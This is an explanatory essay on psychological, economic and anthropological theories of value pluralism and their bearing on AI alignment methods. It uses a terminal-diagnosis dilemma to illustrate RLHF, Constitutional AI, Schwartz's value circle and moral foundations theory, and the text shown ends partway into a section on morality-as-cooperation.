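# Psychological, economic and anthropological theories of value pluralism, and how they could guide AI value alignment

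## What value pluralism is, and which choices an alignment method has to make

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as honesty, freedom, kindness and loyalty, which do not reduce to one. Value monism is the view that they do reduce to one, or that the rest can be ranked by a single value, usually happiness or well-being. A value here is something that a person or group considers good or worth pursuing, not just something they want at the moment.

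Philosophers have argued about pluralism mainly as a question about what is really good. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have instead studied what people in fact value and how they choose when values conflict. Their theories now have a practical use in AI alignment, the task of training AI models to act in line with human values. The companies that do this training have to decide what counts as a value and what happens when two values conflict.

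A daughter might ask an AI assistant whether to tell her father that his cancer is terminal. She thinks he has a right to the truth and may want to settle some things before he dies. She also wants to spare him months of dread, and her family expects children to bear this kind of news on a parent's behalf. Her brother cares about the same things but is sure that telling their father would be cruel. The assistant has to give some answer, even if it only suggests finding out how much the father wants to know.

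### Pluralism, incommensurability and relativism

Monists and pluralists can agree that honesty, comfort and family duty all matter here, but they disagree about why. For a monist about well-being, honesty is good because of what it does for people's lives, so the daughter should choose whichever course leaves people better off overall. A pluralist thinks the father would still have some claim to the truth even if telling him left people worse off overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes the claim that many different things are good, which almost everyone accepts, from the disputed claim that there is more than one basic kind of goodness. So a survey in which people name many values cannot refute monism by itself.

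One argument for pluralism starts from regret. If the daughter is right to tell her father, she may still reasonably regret the untroubled months he loses. Philosophers including Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams took such regret as a sign that two values are at work, since it would be odd to regret choosing more of a thing over less of the same thing. Monists can account for some of this by treating their single value as the standard that makes an action right, and adding that people often meet the standard better by not thinking about it directly. A monist might then want an AI assistant to reason with several values too, in which case the two camps would differ less in practice than in theory.

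Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. Some philosophers use the word for a stronger condition, in which neither value ranks above the other and the two are not equal. The first can hold without the second. For example, a person may have no common scale for honesty and kindness and still be sure that a great kindness justifies a trivial fib. Pluralism does not settle how often the stronger condition holds. The philosopher James Griffin denied that it follows from pluralism, while others accept it but deny that it makes rational choice impossible.

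Pluralism doesn't entail relativism either, the view that value systems are right or wrong only by the standards of some culture or person. A pluralist can think that a society which honours only obedience has missed something valuable. Writers on AI sometimes blur this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes cultural relativity in its account of pluralism, while the encyclopedia entry explicitly excludes it.

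### Conflict within a person and between people

The word "pluralism" also refers to two different facts. One person holds several values, as the daughter does, and different people hold different values or rank the same ones differently, as she and her brother do. Taylor Sorensen identifies both in a dissertation on pluralistic alignment, but most work in this field concerns differences between people.

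Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study conflict within one person and argue that it needs a different remedy from conflict between people. Disagreement between people calls for a fair rule for trading off their claims, whereas resolving one person's conflict requires learning how she wants it settled, which she may not know herself.

Their model gives an exact meaning to being torn. When a person compares two options, add up the weighted evidence that her values supply for the first option, $s^+$, and keep a separate total for the second, $s^-$. Then:

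- if $s^+ + s^-$ is below some threshold, she is indifferent, because little that she cares about is at stake;
- if $s^+ + s^-$ is above the threshold but the gap $|s^+ - s^-|$ is small relative to it, she is in conflict;
- otherwise she has a clear preference.

Some invented numbers show why it helps to keep two totals. Suppose the daughter has 0.45 in favour of telling and 0.40 in favour of silence. Flanigan and Si's example of indifference is whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Suppose she has 0.05 in favour of hitting the sandwich and 0 in favour of hitting the bag. The gap is 0.05 in both cases. With the thresholds at 0.2, she is in conflict over her father and indifferent about the sandwich, but a method that records only the gap will treat the two questions the same way.

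### Where psychologists, economists and anthropologists start

Psychologists start with what motivates individuals and how they judge. They usually treat a value as a broad goal that a person holds across situations. Steinert (2023), in *A Bridge Between Disciplines*, points out that when psychologists speak of a hierarchy of values, they mean the weights that one person gives to various goals. A psychologist would ask how much honesty and care for family each matter to this daughter in general, and would expect the answer to help predict what she does.

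Economists start with choice. The reference article *Values Theory and Research* summarizes their view as "objects have value but people have preferences". A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which people either state or show by choosing. An economist can record that the daughter prefers telling to staying silent without asking why, which is much of the method's appeal. This is also a limit, because her preference looks the same whether it comes from respect for her father or from an inability to keep secrets.

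Anthropologists start with ideas that a group shares. The standard definition comes from Clyde Kluckhohn, who wrote it in 1951 while directing a comparison of five communities in New Mexico. He described a value as a conception of the desirable, explicit or implicit, held by a person or a group, that influences which ends people choose and how they pursue them. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology explains that "desirable" covers only desires that people consider justified, and Graeber (2001), in *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value*, describes values as ideas about what people ought to want. The daughter may badly want to say nothing and leave the room, but that is only a desire. Her value, in Kluckhohn's sense, is the idea that a good child carries bad news on a parent's behalf, which she probably holds because the people around her do.

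Graeber found three senses of the word "value" in social theory. In the sociological sense, "values" are conceptions of what is ultimately good or proper in human life. In the economic sense, "value" is how much people desire a thing, as measured by what they would give up to get it. In the linguistic sense, which comes from Ferdinand de Saussure, value is "meaningful difference", since a word gets its meaning by contrast with other words. Graeber suspected that the three senses belong together, though he admitted it sounds strange to say that the meaning of life has something in common with the price of a refrigerator. Researchers can easily switch between the first two senses without noticing. They might discuss human values in the sociological sense in a paper's introduction, then describe measuring strength of preference in its methods section.

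### How developers align a model

The most common way to align a language model is preference training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. In outline:

1. The model learns to predict how a text continues. This makes it fluent, but gives it no reliable tendency to be helpful or careful.
2. The developers give it a prompt, have it write two answers, and ask a rater which one is better. The rater may be a person or another AI model. They repeat this for thousands of prompts.
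3. They fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score $R$. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

4. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but uses the same kind of comparison.

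Suppose ten raters compare two answers to the daughter. One advises her to tell her father gently, and the other advises her to keep the news from him. Six raters pick the first. A reward model that fits this split exactly will score the first answer about 0.4 higher than the second, and it will retain nothing else from the ten judgments. The split could have come from two camps, each certain of its view, or from ten people who were all torn and picked more or less at random. The difference in scores would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two kinds of pluralism apart.

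Developers can also write their principles down, as in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. They list the principles in ordinary language, the model uses the list to revise its own drafts, and an AI rater then uses it to compare pairs of answers. The principles are open to inspection, which is an advantage. But two principles such as "be honest" and "avoid causing distress" conflict in the diagnosis case, just as the daughter's own values do. Applying them requires a decision. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that it also requires commensuration, or measuring values on one scale, which pluralists deny is possible. This goes a little too far, because people do make decisions, even defensible ones, without a common scale. The harder problem for developers is that the second stage of Constitutional AI is itself preference training, so the rater's decisions become scores again, whatever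 reasoning lay behind them.

### The choices behind a pluralist method

Researchers have responded to such problems with methods that they call pluralistic, collective or democratic. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed a number of these methods and argued, in the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), that many are not based on any theory of value pluralism, although psychologists, economists and anthropologists have studied the subject at length. Without a theory, nobody can say why one pluralist method is better than another. Developers choose an option at each step with what looked to Kasirzadeh like "a little bit of randomness", and they rarely justify their choice.

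Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, divides these choices into two levels. First-order choices put a particular account of values into practice, while second-order choices concern who has the authority to make them and by what process. A related abstract, *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, lists the parts as criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy, of which the first four are first-order.

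| Choice | What someone has to settle | In the diagnosis case |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What counts as a value | Whether a child's duty to shield a parent is on the list at all |
| Origin | Whose values go in | Patients, relatives, doctors, or paid raters who are none of these |
| Measurement | How to find out what those people value | Whether they pick the better of two answers or state a principle about dying parents |
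| Aggregation | How to combine judgments that conflict | Whether a 60% majority for telling makes "tell him" the answer |
| Legitimacy | Who may decide the other four, and how | Whether the company that built the assistant decides alone |

The scheme makes it easier to spot what Kasirzadeh calls pluralistic value-washing, in which a method looks pluralist on the surface but remains monist. For example, a developer could recruit raters from a hundred countries and then average their ratings of "helpfulness" into one score, so that the method is plural only in where its raters come from.

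Kasirzadeh's remedy is a "value card", a document built from the components of the framework, so that outsiders can track what a given system does under each. A card for a typical model might list helpfulness as the criterion, some contractors as the origin, pairwise comparison as the measurement, averaging as the aggregation, and a decision inside the company as the whole basis of legitimacy. (The similarly named "values cards" in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) are something else: each of those describes one value, in a form that the person who holds it can recognise.)

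Disclosing who made the choices in an alignment method does not by itself change who makes them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, where a system's outputs are diverse, from procedural pluralism, where the people affected have a say over the categories, the evidence and the rule for combining judgments. One of its cases is an image generator for public spaces, from a project Mushkani also worked on. Thirty community organisations took part over two years. Participants proposed 634 concepts, workshops reduced these to six criteria such as safety and comfort, and the project gathered 37,710 pairwise comparisons of images. This gave participants a lot of say over the criteria by the field's standards. A majority vote then turned the comparisons into training targets. Evaluators preferred the resulting model to the original more often than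 the reverse, but "neutral" remained a common verdict, which could mean a tie, an unclear image or an evaluator who was torn.

Kasirzadeh also claims, more ambitiously, that there is no single correct way to implement value pluralism, and that converging on pluralism as a universal good would contradict pluralism itself. The first claim is plausible, because if values are plural, the values that bear on the design of a procedure (fairness, speed, expertise) are probably plural too. The second seems weaker. Pluralism is a claim about how many basic values there are, and someone can believe it is true everywhere, and build on it, without contradiction. Neither claim would make every procedure acceptable, since some procedures are worse than others by every relevant value.

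### What 94 alignment papers assumed about values

Kasirzadeh charged in a short talk that the field lacks theory, but gave no tally of papers. Smart and colleagues supplied one in August 2026. They began with four highly cited papers on preference training and related methods, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count, and dropped those that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, which left 94. They then answered thirteen questions about each paper, including whether it defines value, whether it treats value as one thing or many, and whether it takes preferences or principles as the basis of value. They could also answer "not applicable". Five of the researchers divided the reading so that two annotated each paper.

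Most of the papers (79%) neither defined nor described what they meant by values. To represent values, 82% used preferences and 9% used principles. Most (87%) used some form of utility maximisation, which in practice means training a model to get the highest score, and 91% did not specify which group of people the model was meant to follow.

The sample was likely to be full of preferences and scores because it was drawn from papers that cite four landmark papers on training with human preferences. Smart and colleagues themselves call the 87% unsurprising, because maximising a score is built into RLHF. The sample also stops in 2024, just as pluralistic alignment was getting under way, and ranking by citations favours older work. Two of the published figures are inconsistent. Smart and colleagues say that 29 of the 94 papers reported the number of raters, but also that 77% of the papers with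 human raters did not. The second figure would mean that at most 21 papers reported it.

Low agreement between the readers is a bigger problem for some of the findings. Average agreement is around 85% according to the paper's text, but about 70% across the fifteen rows of its table. The readers agreed 85.5% of the time on preferences versus principles, but 54% of the time on monism versus pluralism, with a kappa of 0.22 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect). The low figure is understandable. Smart and colleagues call the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory "ultimately monistic" because people resolve conflicts among his basic values by their order of importance, but another reader could just as well call a ranked list of several values pluralist.

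The same difficulty affects their main conclusion, that anyone who optimises preferences is committed to a set of beliefs about values, including monism. Flanigan and Si's formal work points to a weaker commitment. They show that Bradley–Terry and similar models are a special case of their own pluralist model, the case where a person can apply each value to one decision at a time and all the evidence reduces to a single difference in score. An engineer can therefore believe in many values and still train on one number, but must still assume that the values trade off against each other on a common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this assumption to rational choice theory.

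The 79% figure is more reliable but still imperfect, since the readers agreed on that question three times in four. Researchers who needed a list of values often used an existing one, usually "helpful, honest and harmless", which Anthropic's researchers proposed in 2021.

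## Choosing a list of values: Schwartz's ten motives

Psychologists have been listing what people value since the 1930s, and the list they use most today, by Shalom Schwartz, has ten values. Schwartz puts "helpful" and "honest" under the same value, benevolence. "Harmless" is closest to another, conformity, which includes holding back from actions that might hurt or upset others. So "helpful, honest and harmless" covers roughly two of the ten. Those may be the right values for an assistant, but a developer who has never seen a longer list hasn't weighed them against the alternatives.

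### From Rokeach's 36 values to Schwartz's ten

Schwartz built on the work of Milton Rokeach, a psychologist who proposed in 1973 that everyone holds the same 36 values and that people differ only in how they rank them. Eighteen are "terminal" values, or desirable end states, such as self-respect and pleasure, and eighteen are "instrumental" values, or ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage. In Rokeach's survey, people rank each set by importance. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, notes that Rokeach considered this ranking a crucial part of who someone is.

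Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, objects that no theory guided the choice of the 36 values and that tradition and power are missing. A researcher also can't work out from a bare list which values tend to conflict.

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty is a value in this sense because it matters at work, in sport and among friends. A rule such as "Tell patients their diagnosis" is a norm, since it concerns one kind of act. A person's value priorities are the relative importance she gives to each value on the list. Most actions serve some values and work against others, so Schwartz argues that the trade-off among all the relevant values guides people. Going to church, in his example, may express tradition and conformity but work against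 pleasure and novelty.

To get from this definition to a list, Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats values as the goals people need in order to cope with three requirements of human survival:

- the biological needs of individuals;
- the need to coordinate with other people;
- the need of groups to survive and do well.

For example, Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* derives conformity from the need for coordination and group survival, since people who live together have to restrain impulses that would hurt others. It derives self-direction from the individual's need for mastery and from the autonomy that dealing with other people requires.

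These derivations make it plausible that people in every society would recognise the ten values, but they don't show that there are exactly ten. Schwartz himself thinks motives shade into one another like colours, and in 1992 he called his division of them "arbitrary". In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same range into 19 values.

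| Value | Its goal | Narrower values in the list of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Same |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Same |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Same |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal; societal |
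| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Interpersonal; rules |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Same |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

That makes 17. The other two are face (keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation), which falls between power and security, and humility, which falls between conformity and concern for others.

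The longer list is worth using when the parts of one value behave differently. In an Italian sample, older people gave more importance than younger people to two parts of universalism, protecting nature (a correlation of 0.26 with age) and equality and justice (0.17), but less to another part, tolerance of people unlike themselves (−0.13). A single score for universalism would average out these differences.

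### The circle, and how well it fits

Schwartz's most original claim is that the values form a circle, arranged by how compatible they are. The circle follows the order of the table, with the last value, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. He places two values side by side when one action can serve both, as chasing a promotion serves achievement and power. He places them far apart when pursuing one tends to get in the way of the other. Achievement is a long way from benevolence, for example, because working for one's own success often gets in the way of helping people who need it.

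Two oppositions summarise Schwartz's ten motives. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

Researchers usually test the circle with multidimensional scaling. They give a questionnaire to many people and calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of items correlate. A program then plots the items as points on a plane, placing highly correlated items close together and weakly correlated ones far apart, as nearly as two dimensions allow. If people who care about wealth also tend to care about authority, those two points end up near each other. The researchers then check whether they can draw boundaries around the items for each value, and whether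 the resulting regions come in the predicted order. Schwartz reports support from 210 samples in 67 countries, though most of the samples were students or schoolteachers.

The circle also predicts that if an attitude correlates most highly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Among 395 Germans, belief in discipline and obedience to authority correlated 0.54 with conformity. In one direction from conformity, the correlations were 0.29 for tradition, −0.14 for benevolence, −0.38 for universalism and −0.40 for self-direction. In the other, they were 0.30 for security, 0.15 for power, −0.02 for achievement, −0.05 for hedonism and −0.08 for stimulation. This is more convincing than another map that appears to fit the circle, because nobody had to draw boundaries between the values.

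Stricter tests have given Schwartz's circle less support. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, point out that reading the maps is subjective and that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles. They collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 65 countries and about 251,000 people, and sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns. They then fitted a model in which the correlation between two values must fall as the angle between them grows. Only three of the eight clusters fitted well and matched Schwartz's order. Some of the misfit may be noise, since the smallest sample had 27 people. The data are also mostly European, with only eight of the 318 tables from sub-Saharan Africa and one from India.

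Some of Schwartz's own results don't fit his theory neatly either. Several values were not clearly distinct among Black South Africans and among 12-year-old girls in Uganda. When Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries, benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples, and the researchers say they have no definitive explanation. The swap doesn't change the main oppositions between values, because the two are neighbours. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch later studied 53,472 people and reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups.

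A list can also fail by leaving something out. Researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought Schwartz had missed in their own cultures, and the additions fitted into the existing ten. He also argued that a missing value would leave an empty region on the maps, and that no large empty regions had appeared. Yet he and his colleagues added face as a separate value in 2012, partly because it filled a gap between power and security that earlier maps had often shown. The list probably has no huge gaps, but for twenty years it had no separate entry for face, which matters greatly in some societies.

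### The two questionnaires, and centring

The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 abstract terms, such as "equality" or "wealth", each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from 0 for "not important" to 7 for "of supreme importance", with −1 for anything opposed to their values. They begin by picking their most and least important values, which gives them reference points for rating the rest.

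People with little schooling found this hard, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which now exists in versions of 21, 40 and 57 items. Each item describes someone in a sentence or two, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much this person is like them. Schwartz's team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel could understand it.

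The portraits seem to work better. Schwartz reports that all ten values formed separate regions on the maps in 30% of samples with the older survey, 44% with the 40-item portraits and 80% with the latest version. Individuals' scores on the two formats match only moderately. Among Israeli students, the correlation between students' two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Group averages matched much more closely, with the students' average ratings of the ten values correlating 0.95 across the two formats.

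With either questionnaire, some people rate nearly everything as important and others hardly anything. Researchers deal with this by centring, which means subtracting each person's own average from all of that person's ratings. Suppose an aunt and an uncle of the daughter in the diagnosis case rate four of the values from 1 to 6. (A real analysis would use all the items.)

| | Aunt's rating | Aunt, centred | Uncle's rating | Uncle, centred |
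|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | +1 | 5 | +2 |
| Self-direction | 6 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| Tradition | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| Power | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The aunt gives tradition a higher raw rating than the uncle does (5 against 4), but it is only average among her ratings, while he rates it above most other values. Based on their centred scores, he will probably side with tradition if it conflicts with self-direction, and she probably will not. Schwartz argues that researchers should measure relative importance because trade-offs between values guide behaviour.

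Centring discards some information. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating doesn't just reflect a habit of giving high ratings. Someone who rates every value low may really live by values less than other people do. Centring can also change results considerably. In research they cite, the correlation between valuing power and agreeableness was −0.25 with raw ratings and −0.57 with centred ones.

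Their analysis also clarifies that values "conflict" on the circle in the sense that people seldom put both first, though many people care about both. In five samples, between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations among the ten values were positive, so people who rate one value highly tend to rate most of the others highly too. Centred scores always add up to zero, so a high score for one value forces lower scores elsewhere, and this alone produces some negative correlations. Centring doesn't fully explain the circle, however, because Borg and Bardi also found it in the raw ratings once they allowed one extra dimension for each person's average.

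### What the list does with the diagnosis case

Schwartz's theory describes part of the daughter's problem well. Her father may want to decide for himself how to spend his last months, which is self-direction. Her family's custom that children carry such news for a parent is tradition. These two values lie on opposite sides of the circle, so a developer could reasonably expect users to disagree over the question and their answers to follow their wider priorities. But the questionnaires measure how much people value their own freedom, and the daughter could value hers highly without extending the same freedom to her father.

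The theory does less well with the conflict that probably bothers her most, between honesty and kindness. The list of ten puts both under benevolence. A person who always tells hard truths and a person who tells kind lies can get the same benevolence score, because the survey averages "honest" with "helpful", "forgiving" and the rest. The list of 19 doesn't help, since Schwartz and colleagues left honesty out of the benevolence items. The circle shows only how values relate across a population, and two values that go together there can still conflict in a particular case.

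Sorting values by motive is also useful because a good assistant would respond differently to each motive. If the daughter wants to stay silent because she can't bear to see her father suffer, her motive is benevolence. If she is afraid of what her relatives will say, it is conformity, and if she thinks this is how her family does things, it is tradition. In the first case, the assistant might suggest finding out what her father wants to know. In the second, it might talk about how to handle the relatives.

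Her brother might fill in the questionnaire exactly as she does and still disagree with her about telling their father. People's priorities often predict their specific opinions only weakly. When Schwartz and colleagues used values to predict agreement with the statement that it is hard to get ahead without lots of money, the relevant values from the list of ten explained 14.3% of the variation between people, and those from the list of 19 explained 16.5%. A developer who knew a user's whole profile would still often guess the user's answer to a specific question wrong.

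Still, alignment researchers could use much of Schwartz's theory. The list is short enough to work with and broad enough to show what a set of training criteria leaves out. Researchers can use the circle to decide in advance which conflicts to look for. The questionnaires also have a long record of use on people, which most ad hoc lists of principles lack. Researchers have already trained models on Schwartz's values and given his questionnaires to models.

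The theory gives a developer no basis for deciding which priorities are right. It provides no grounds, for example, for judging a profile that puts power first and universalism last to be worse than any other. Average priorities are fairly similar in most countries, but that doesn't show they are right, since people can agree and still be mistaken.

The list also mixes moral values with others. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*, Alverson introduces the list to students of ethical leadership and warns them that not all values are moral. It includes pleasure, excitement and wealth, which is sensible in a theory of motivation, and an assistant that helps plan holidays should take pleasure seriously. But it would be odd to count a widespread liking for dominance over others in favour of an answer about a dying man. A developer who uses the list for moral questions needs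 some other theory to decide which of the ten values should count.

### Is the theory monistic?

Ranking values by importance doesn't reduce them to a single value, which would mean claiming that the others are good only because of that one. Smart and colleagues miss this difference when they call Schwartz's theory "ultimately monistic" because an order of importance settles conflicts, a charge that would make the theory a poor basis for a pluralist method if it were true. Suppose the daughter puts benevolence above tradition and breaks with her family's custom. She has given up one thing she values for another, and may regret it, without concluding that tradition is a form of benevolence or that customs matter only when they make people happy.

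Schwartz's respondents rank their values by importance, meaning how much each value matters to them. Importance is not a further value that they pursue, so their ranking differs from that of monists, who sometimes rank other values by a single one, such as happiness.

The objection also depends on a stricter hierarchy than Schwartz's. Steinert reports, after comments from Schwartz, that the theory allows two or more values to be equally important to a person, whereas Rokeach assumed that every value ranks above or below every other. Schwartz also holds that a value's effect on an action depends on its relevance as well as its importance. Suppose the two are multiplied, which is the simplest way to combine them, and the daughter gives benevolence an importance of 6 and tradition 4. If benevolence has a relevance of 0.5 at a funeral and tradition 0.9, tradition has the larger effect (3.6 against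 3.0), even though it is less important to her.

A better argument for monism would start from the three needs, but it would not show that survival is the one basic value. Even if all ten values arose because they help people survive, people may now hold them for other reasons. A taste for novelty may have helped people's ancestors find food, but a person who takes up the cello at sixty is not trying to survive.

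Smart and colleagues are right about a related point. Respondents rate all ten values on one scale, and centring treats one point on benevolence as equal to one point on power. This method assumes that people can compare how much different values matter to them, which a strong believer in incommensurability might reject. It doesn't assume that the values are equally good, or good in the same way. Schwartz describes which values people hold, so a philosopher who thinks that only happiness is good could accept all his findings.

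The ten values yield a single number only if a developer combines them, for example by scoring how well an answer serves each value, weighting those scores by a user's priorities and adding them up. The questionnaires can supply the weights, but they provide no evidence that adding is the right way to combine the scores.

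## Choosing a list of moral concerns: foundations, cooperation and relationships

Schwartz started from people's goals in life, whereas four other theories start from moral judgment and list the concerns people raise when they call an act right or wrong. The lists range from three to seven items, largely because researchers derived them in different ways.

### Shweder's three ethics

In the 1980s many developmental psychologists held that moral rules in every culture concern harm, rights or justice, and that rules about food or mourning are only conventions. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues tested this by asking people in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in India, and in Hyde Park, Chicago, to judge acts that broke social norms. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair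 in the ten days after his father's death, because this violated rules about "death pollution". They saw the rule against haircuts as more than a convention, even though a haircut has no obvious victim.

Shweder's team later took the reasons that Indian participants gave for their judgments and grouped them by cluster analysis, a technique that puts together themes that tend to occur together. The reasons fell into three groups:

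- **Autonomy:** harm, rights, justice and individual freedom.
- **Community:** duty, hierarchy and a person's role in a family or other group.
- **Divinity:** the sacred, purity and sin.

Autonomy is close to what earlier psychologists meant by morality, and people in many cultures seem to share it as a moral concern. A textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges reports that children in countries as different as Turkey, China and Brazil think it is wrong to harm others.

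A fourth ethic would have to come from reasons that fit none of the three. The list rests on explanations from one town, so it wouldn't be surprising if reasons from elsewhere called for one. Researchers usually measure the ethics by interviewing people and coding their reasons. Jensen, in *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, did this with 80 adults in India and the United States. In both countries, progressive participants appealed to autonomy more than orthodox ones did, and to divinity less. A developer who labeled Indian users "divinity" and American users "autonomy" would misdescribe many people in both countries.

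### Fiske's four relationships

Alan Fiske, also an anthropologist, began with how people deal with each other. He argued in 1992 that they build their relationships from four models:

- In **communal sharing**, people treat each other as equivalent and pool what they have, as at a family meal.
- In **authority ranking**, they follow an order of rank.
- In **equality matching**, they keep things even, for example by taking turns.
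- In **market pricing**, they deal in ratios, such as prices and wages.

Fiske drew on fieldwork in Burkina Faso and on earlier social theory, but his best argument for stopping at four models is that they match the four standard scales of measurement. Communal sharing only sorts people into "us" and "not us". Authority ranking puts people in order. Equality matching also measures differences, such as how many turns someone owes, and market pricing adds ratios. A fifth model would therefore need its own mathematical structure, which is a stricter requirement than finding another topic that people care about.

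Researchers measure the models by asking people to rate particular relationships. They have also studied slips in which people call someone by the wrong name, and found that people tend to use the name of someone with whom they have the same kind of relationship, such as calling one boss by another's name.

Tage Rai and Fiske turned this into a theory of morality in 2011. They claimed that moral judgments regulate relationships and that each model has its own moral motive: unity, hierarchy, equality or proportionality. The same act can be right in one relationship and wrong in another. Splitting a bill to the penny is fair among colleagues, but a mother might be hurt if her son did it. Rai and Fiske accept that even violence can seem like a duty to people who think a relationship requires it.

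### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, is the best known of the four in AI research. They reviewed work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, and proposed five "foundations" on which cultures build their moralities: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2013 Jesse Graham, Haidt and colleagues published the tests that a new candidate should meet:

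- people commonly judge third parties by it;
- they react to violations with automatic feelings;
- it is widespread, though it need not be universal;
- there is evidence that people are born prepared to learn it;
- an existing evolutionary model explains it.

Most of these are matters of degree, so they help people argue about a candidate foundation but don't settle the argument. The number of foundations has changed as a result. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of six that includes liberty. Atari and colleagues also list six, but they reached that number by splitting fairness in two.

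Atari and colleagues had a good reason to split fairness into equality and proportionality. Critics of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire complained that it neglected equality, and that "fairness" could mean either equal shares or rewards in line with contribution. The original has 30 items, which ask people how relevant various concerns are to their moral judgments and how much they agree with certain statements. Drawing on Rai and Fiske, Atari and colleagues wrote 116 new items and cut them to 36 over several rounds of testing, with six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

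A total of 3,902 people in 19 countries answered the final pool of items. Their scores for equality and proportionality correlated only 0.21 on average, from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. So knowing whether a Belgian thinks everyone should earn about the same is almost no help in predicting whether they think hard workers should earn more. If a developer tells raters to pick the "fairer" of two answers about pay, the raters could take "fairer" to mean either more equal or more proportional to work.

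### Do the foundations hold outside the West?

Researchers check a questionnaire's structure by factor analysis, which tests whether answers group together as the theory predicts. For the original questionnaire, a five-factor model fit better than simpler ones in several countries, but its fit was still well below the usual standards. In the United States, answers about care and fairness formed one group and answers about the other three foundations formed another, while in Iran all five were closely related. A British study suggested two factors, compassion and traditionalism.

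Two large comparisons used the same 20-item short form but produced different results. One, across 27 countries, found that scores were not comparable. The other, Doğruyol and colleagues' *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* (2019), found that the five factors held in 30 societies. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) These results conflict less than they seem to, because Doğruyol and colleagues also found that individual items related to the foundations differently in WEIRD and other societies. People may have the same five concerns but understand the questions differently.

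The revised questionnaire does better. Atari and colleagues found the same six groups across their 19 countries, though the overall fit index was 0.896, just under the usual threshold of 0.90. They also tested whether people with the same level of concern give an item the same rating in every country. For purity, 39.5% of these baseline ratings differed between countries, above the accepted limit of 25%, while loyalty was just within the limit at 24.6%.

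The purity items are an odd mixture. Those on chastity and virginity are closely related, with loadings of 0.84 and 0.79 (a loading measures how strongly an item reflects a factor). An item about preferring natural medicines to chemically identical artificial ones has a loading of only 0.25, and one about treating the body as a temple reflects authority (0.37) more than purity (0.21). "Purity" may be two or three separate concerns that Western psychologists grouped together because they found them equally foreign.

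The data also come only from people "educated enough to complete the surveys online", as the researchers admit in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024). *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead derives categories from traditional societies' own lists of acts that bring divine punishment.

### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality-as-cooperation has the most strictly derived list of moral concerns. In some games one player's gain is another's loss, but in others both can gain by cooperating. Curry holds that morality is the collection of solutions people have evolved or invented for getting those joint gains.

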